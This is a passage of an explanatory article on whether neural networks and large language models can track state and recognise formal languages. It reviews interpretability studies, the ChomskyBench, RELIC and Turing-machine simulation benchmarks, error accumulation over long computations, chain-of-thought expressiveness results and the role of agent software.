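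Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked for such mechanisms in language models. They trained the models to track three or five objects, like cups in a row, through sequences of 100 rearrangements. They considered four possible methods and worked out what each would look like inside the model.

Li and colleagues' main technique was to overwrite part of the network's memory. They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first rearrangement. During the second run, they replaced one layer's internal values for an opening stretch of the sequence with those from the first run. If the answer changed to match the first run, the substituted values must have carried the information that determined the answer. He and Wu's 2026 experiment, which altered a network's count of its own steps, used the same idea. Li and colleagues also trained simple classifiers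 to read the current arrangement from each layer, although this shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it.

No model showed any sign of tracking the cups one step at a time. Some models combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combined the results in pairs, and so on, which covers 100 rearrangements in seven rounds. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible arrangements, and then used a similar pairing method to identify the correct one among those left. Two training runs that differed only in the order of the examples could produce different methods.

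Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. Models that began by working out whether the number of swaps was odd or even still got that right at lengths where they got the final arrangement wrong. The other models began to get both wrong at the same length, which was usually greater than the length at which the first kind began to fail. Li and colleagues found these patterns reliable enough to sort models by them in later experiments, instead of examining each one internally.

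Li and colleagues note that a model using one of these methods must show the expected internal pattern, but that a model could also show the pattern while doing something more complicated.

### From sampled states to strings of any length

Most inspection has the same limitation as testing, because researchers watch a network process a finite number of strings. Four distinct clusters of internal states on strings of 100 symbols could spread out and merge on strings of 10,000.

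Knowing the network's equations allows a stronger argument. Suppose we draw a region around each cluster and prove that each symbol moves every point in a region, including points we never observed, into a single region. The network can then never leave the regions, however long the string is. If the network also gives the same answer at every point within a region, it behaves as a finite-state automaton on strings of every length.

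Whether such a proof exists depends on how the network handles small errors. Suppose a parity network stores its answer as a number near 0 or 1, tolerates errors of up to 0.1, and adds an error of up to 0.0001 at each step. If each update also halves the existing error, the total never exceeds 0.0002 and the network stays correct on strings of any length. If updates leave the existing error unchanged, the total could exceed 0.1 after 1,000 steps. A test on strings of 500 symbols would find no mistakes in either network.

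Each value of a counter would require its own region, so a network that counts needs a different kind of proof, like those Lan and colleagues gave for their small networks.

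## What formal-language tests of large language models show

Anyone can test a large language model on a formal language by typing a rule and a string into a prompt. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, models made many mistakes even on short strings and small machines. The scores from one benchmark give little support to its paper's conclusion that accuracy falls with each level of the Chomsky hierarchy. In other tests, which stay at a single level, accuracy collapses as the number of steps grows. Results also depend on how much a model can write before it answers and which software it can use.

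### Stating the rule in the prompt

Researchers who train a small network on aⁿbⁿ know every string in its training data, so they can test whether it handles longer ones. With a ready-made language model, outside testers don't know the training data, and aⁿbⁿ is common in textbooks. The prompt also usually states the rule, so the test shows whether the model can follow a rule, whereas the starling experiments tested whether the birds could discover one.

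The context window, the longest text a model can take in at once, limits every test because the rule, the string and any reasoning the model writes must all fit into it.

Stating the rule can also move a task higher in the Chomsky hierarchy. Suppose an automaton with k states could read a description of any finite-state automaton, followed by a string, and decide whether the described automaton accepts the string. After reading the description, it would be in one of its k states, so it could recognize only languages that need at most k states. Some regular languages need more, so no finite-state automaton can follow every finite-state rule. A test on regular languages that states the rule therefore requires more than finite-state power if the rules can be of any size.

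### Scores by level in ChomskyBench

Dong, Xiao and colleagues introduced ChomskyBench, a set of 115 tasks covering all four levels of the Chomsky hierarchy, in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (April 2026). They took about 15 per cent of the tasks from textbooks and wrote the rest.

Dong and colleagues' published example describes a tape machine that recognises mirror strings by crossing off matching letters at the two ends. The model has to run the machine on abba and report the number of steps, the final state and how many marks of two kinds the machine made. A program runs the same machine, and the answer counts as correct only if every part matches. Dong and colleagues describe this as checking the reasoning trace, but the program checks only these few values, so it would accept a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

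The example has two other problems. It is classed as context-sensitive because of the machine it uses, although the language of mirror strings is context-free. The printed rules also give two moves for reading an a in one state, and according to a comment in the checking program, context determines which one applies. A model that follows the printed rules exactly therefore can't determine which move the program counts as correct. Dong and colleagues had a second team write the checking programs independently to catch errors, so this may be an isolated case.

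They gave the tasks to 12 models released in 2024 and 2025. The best, OpenAI's o3, got 28 per cent of them right, and GPT-5 got 20 per cent. The table shows the percentage correct at each level and splits the context-free level by whether the pushdown automaton is deterministic. The averages are unweighted.

| Level | o3 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Average of 12 models | o3's seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
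| Regular | 33 | 25 | 6 | 22 | 21 |
| Deterministic context-free | 21 | 7 | 18 | 13 | 26 |
| Nondeterministic context-free | 29 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 44 |
| Context-sensitive | 25 | 21 | 9 | 10 | 77 |
| Recursively enumerable | 22 | 22 | 10 | 11 | 40 |

The average score falls from 22 per cent at the bottom of the hierarchy to 11 per cent at the top. Dong and colleagues report a "sharp, monotonic decrease", but the average rises twice along the way. They illustrate the decrease with o3's scores in the last three rows, leaving out its lowest score, on the deterministic context-free tasks. Between the bottom level and the top, o3's score falls by about 12 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of that difference with so few tasks.

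DeepSeek V3.1 did worst on the regular tasks. If scores measured computing power, the model would have some context-free ability but hardly any finite-state ability, which makes no sense because every regular language is also context-free. In its reasoning mode, where it writes more before answering, it scored 21 per cent on the regular tasks and 4 per cent on the context-sensitive ones, so changing a setting can change which level a model does worst on.

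The level scores also don't fit the published task counts. Dong and colleagues list 15 nondeterministic context-free tasks, but o3's exact score of 28.6 per cent matches six correct answers out of 21 and no whole number out of 15. Six out of 15 would be 40 per cent, which would make this o3's best level.

The finding on efficiency is more convincing. Ordinary programs solved the tasks in under a thousandth of a second, while the models' average times ranged from about ten seconds to six minutes. When Dong and colleagues gave it 32 attempts at each task, DeepSeek V3.1 produced at least one correct answer on 39 per cent of tasks, up from 12.5 per cent with one attempt. Each doubling of attempts added about five percentage points, so they estimate that reaching 90 per cent would take more than 10,000 attempts and a perfect judge to pick out the correct answers. They conclude that the models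 are inefficient, not that they have reached an absolute limit. This makes it hard to interpret the scores as computational classes, since extra attempts wouldn't give a model memory it lacked.

### Larger grammars and longer strings

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used only context-free grammars and varied their size. Its 200 randomly generated grammars had up to about 500 rules for combining symbols, and its strings had up to 50 symbols. Each prompt contained a grammar and a string, and the task was to determine whether the grammar generates the string. Because the grammars were random, they were almost certainly not in the models' training data.

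Petty and colleagues tested OpenAI's models between 14 April and 1 May 2025. o3 scored 70.4 per cent, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4 and o4-mini 59.2, where guessing would give 50. The other five models scored between 48 and 54 per cent. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings, but all of them fell to near chance on the largest grammars. Accuracy began to drop quickly when strings reached 5 to 15 symbols, depending on the model.

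All the problems were at the same level of the hierarchy, but they required different amounts of work. Standard methods take time proportional to the number of rules multiplied by the cube of the string's length, so going from 5 symbols to 50 multiplies the work by 1,000. The models' reasoning didn't grow correspondingly. It was longest on fairly short strings, at about a tenth of the permitted length, and then got shorter. The GPT-4.1 models, whose reasoning is visible, went from trying to derive the string to guessing from features such as its length.

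RELIC's incorrect strings are random sequences of symbols, not near misses, so scores above 50 per cent may partly reflect superficial differences between correct and incorrect strings. Like ChomskyBench, RELIC assigns a level of the Chomsky hierarchy to the description in the prompt, and this level can be higher than that of the language described. For example, a random context-free grammar may generate a regular language.

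### How mistakes build up over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to show how small changes in reliability affect long tasks. With p = 0.99, the chance of success is 82 per cent for 20 steps and 13 per cent for 200.

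The number of steps alone could make scores fall as the level rises. A pushdown automaton can check a mirror string of 20 letters in about 20 steps, but a tape machine that crosses off letters at both ends takes about 200. A model that simulated each step of both machines with 99 per cent reliability would do well on the "context-free" task and badly on the "context-sensitive" one, even though the language and the error rate per step were the same.

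Dong and colleagues say that their string lengths overlapped between levels, and that accuracy fell more steeply from one level to the next than it did with length within a level. They give no figures for this, and strings of equal length can still require different numbers of steps. The amount of work does seem to have differed, since o3 took nearly four times as long on context-sensitive tasks as on regular ones.

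Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The error rate rose as the task went on, partly because models were more likely to make mistakes when their earlier ones were in the context. Earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on models trained to reason before answering. In September 2025, GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100 steps in a single turn, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

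The clearest test of how the length of a computation affects accuracy uses only Turing machines. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, November 2026) reports results for 116 random machines that halt after 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 steps. Each of four models carried out one step per turn, and a run ended at the first mistake. Accuracy fell sharply after about 20 steps for all four. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but fewer than a quarter of its runs were still correct from step 60 onwards. A constant error rate of just over 2 per cent per step would be enough to bring the share that low by step 60.

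Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, was the oldest model in the test, but it did better than GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out between December 2025 and April 2026. Lima and colleagues used the providers' default settings, so the models may have done different amounts of reasoning. Stronger models have come out since, and these scores don't measure the limits of those models.

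Showing the model only the rules and the current tape, without the earlier conversation, lowered accuracy. Lima and colleagues suspect that seeing its earlier reasoning helps a model get the next step right, but they don't explain how. *LEAD* (2026) also finds that accuracy falls over many simple steps, but reports that splitting a task into isolated steps makes models more reliable.

An experimenter could test the effect of a machine's level in the Chomsky hierarchy by having the same model run a finite-state automaton, a pushdown automaton and a tape machine for 50 steps each, with rule tables and answers of equal length. If the model's performance still differed between machines, that would suggest that some kinds of memory are harder to keep track of in text. The result wouldn't place the model in a formal-language class, because a finite-state automaton can reproduce any of these machines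 for 50 steps.

### Written reasoning as memory

A transformer that answers immediately can recognise only languages in TC⁰, but writing intermediate steps gives it a form of memory, because it can read back what it has written. To compute parity, for example, it can write after each symbol whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. For 1101 it would write "odd, even, even, odd", and each entry depends only on the previous entry and the current symbol.

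Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token (a unit of text, such as a word or part of a word) for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote on the tape and the direction the head moved. The transformer can use these records to find the symbol in the current cell without copying out the whole tape. It works out the head's position from the moves so far, then looks up the symbol written when the head was last there.

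Attention produces averages instead of totals, so at step i the position x appears as x/i, which changes with i. But the network can also compute 1/i, and the pair (x/i, 1/i) always points in the same direction as (x, 1). Rescaling every such pair to the same length removes the effect of i, so equal positions match exactly.

The table shows how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it can write for a string of n symbols. The last row comes from a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

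| Written steps | What transformers can recognise |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | Only languages that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Every regular language, but nothing above the context-sensitive level |
| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the languages that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time |
| Unlimited | Every language that a Turing machine can recognise |

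A number of steps proportional to the string's length isn't enough to recognize every context-free language, unless someone finds a much faster way to parse them. A model that wrote less as RELIC's strings got longer could not have been using a correct general method.

Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions assume idealised attention and numbers whose precision grows with the length of the text. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, proved that ordinary softmax attention is enough for Turing-completeness. They used a version of C-RASP that can write intermediate steps, which links the result to programs that transformers can learn and then apply to strings longer than those they were trained on. None of these proofs shows that a particular commercial model has learned such a method.

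### The software around the model

A model in everyday use has a fixed context window, which can hold only finitely many different token sequences. If the model always picks the most probable next token, its choice depends only on the sequence in the window. Viriyasuthee (2026), in *Computability of Agentic Systems*, therefore classifies such a model as a finite-state machine.

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that many proofs of Turing-completeness don't apply to such a model, because they use a larger window or more precise numbers for longer inputs. In their analysis, the power of a real system depends on what its software does when the text no longer fits:

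- If the software replaces older text with a short summary, the system has a fixed amount of memory and stays at the finite-state level.
- If the software shows the model the start of a long string, deletes the first token and adds the model's output to the end, the system has memory proportional to the input, like a linear bounded automaton.
- If the software can run arbitrary programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever model it contains.

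*Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) argues that existing models are universal computers when they generate text step by step. It finds that untrained networks with random weights are too, given a specially constructed code for the symbols. Universality in this sense can't explain why one trained model scores higher than another.

Viriyasuthee uses the Chomsky hierarchy to classify the software instead. A system that breaks a task into nested sub-tasks and returns to the larger task after finishing each one works like a pushdown automaton. A system that can also look up its own earlier results may be as powerful as a Turing machine, depending on how it searches them. The hierarchy suits these systems better than it suits a bare transformer because they differ in how they store and retrieve information.

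External memory can also improve scores on short tasks. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, tested three models on arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operators. Each model was tested with two methods. It either answered in a single response or chose and calculated one operation at a time, while simple software that did no arithmetic stored the expression and substituted each result. With 30 operators, the second method was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model. Expressions this short fit easily into a context window, so the gain came from fewer mistakes, not a higher computational class.

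Letting the model run code changes the test much more. A program of a few lines can compare the numbers of a's and b's in a file of a hundred letters or a hundred million. The model only has to write the program, while the computer supplies the memory that grows with the string. Success would show that the model can find a correct method and that the combined system can apply it, but not that the model can keep count itself.

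A dispute about the Tower of Hanoi puzzle concerns this difference. Moving n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight discs take 255. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported that reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight discs, although the answers fitted within their context windows. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that models can write a short program that solves the puzzle, and that they shorten long lists of moves. With eight discs, however, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 moves, so shortened answers can't fully explain why models that could describe the method couldn't carry it out reliably.

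Asking a model to write an automaton rather than classify strings avoids part of the problem with finite tests. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) describes a test in which models write a finite-state automaton for a given language. A program can then check whether it agrees with a correct automaton on strings of every length. A correct answer shows that the model can specify the language, but the model might still make mistakes when classifying strings itself.
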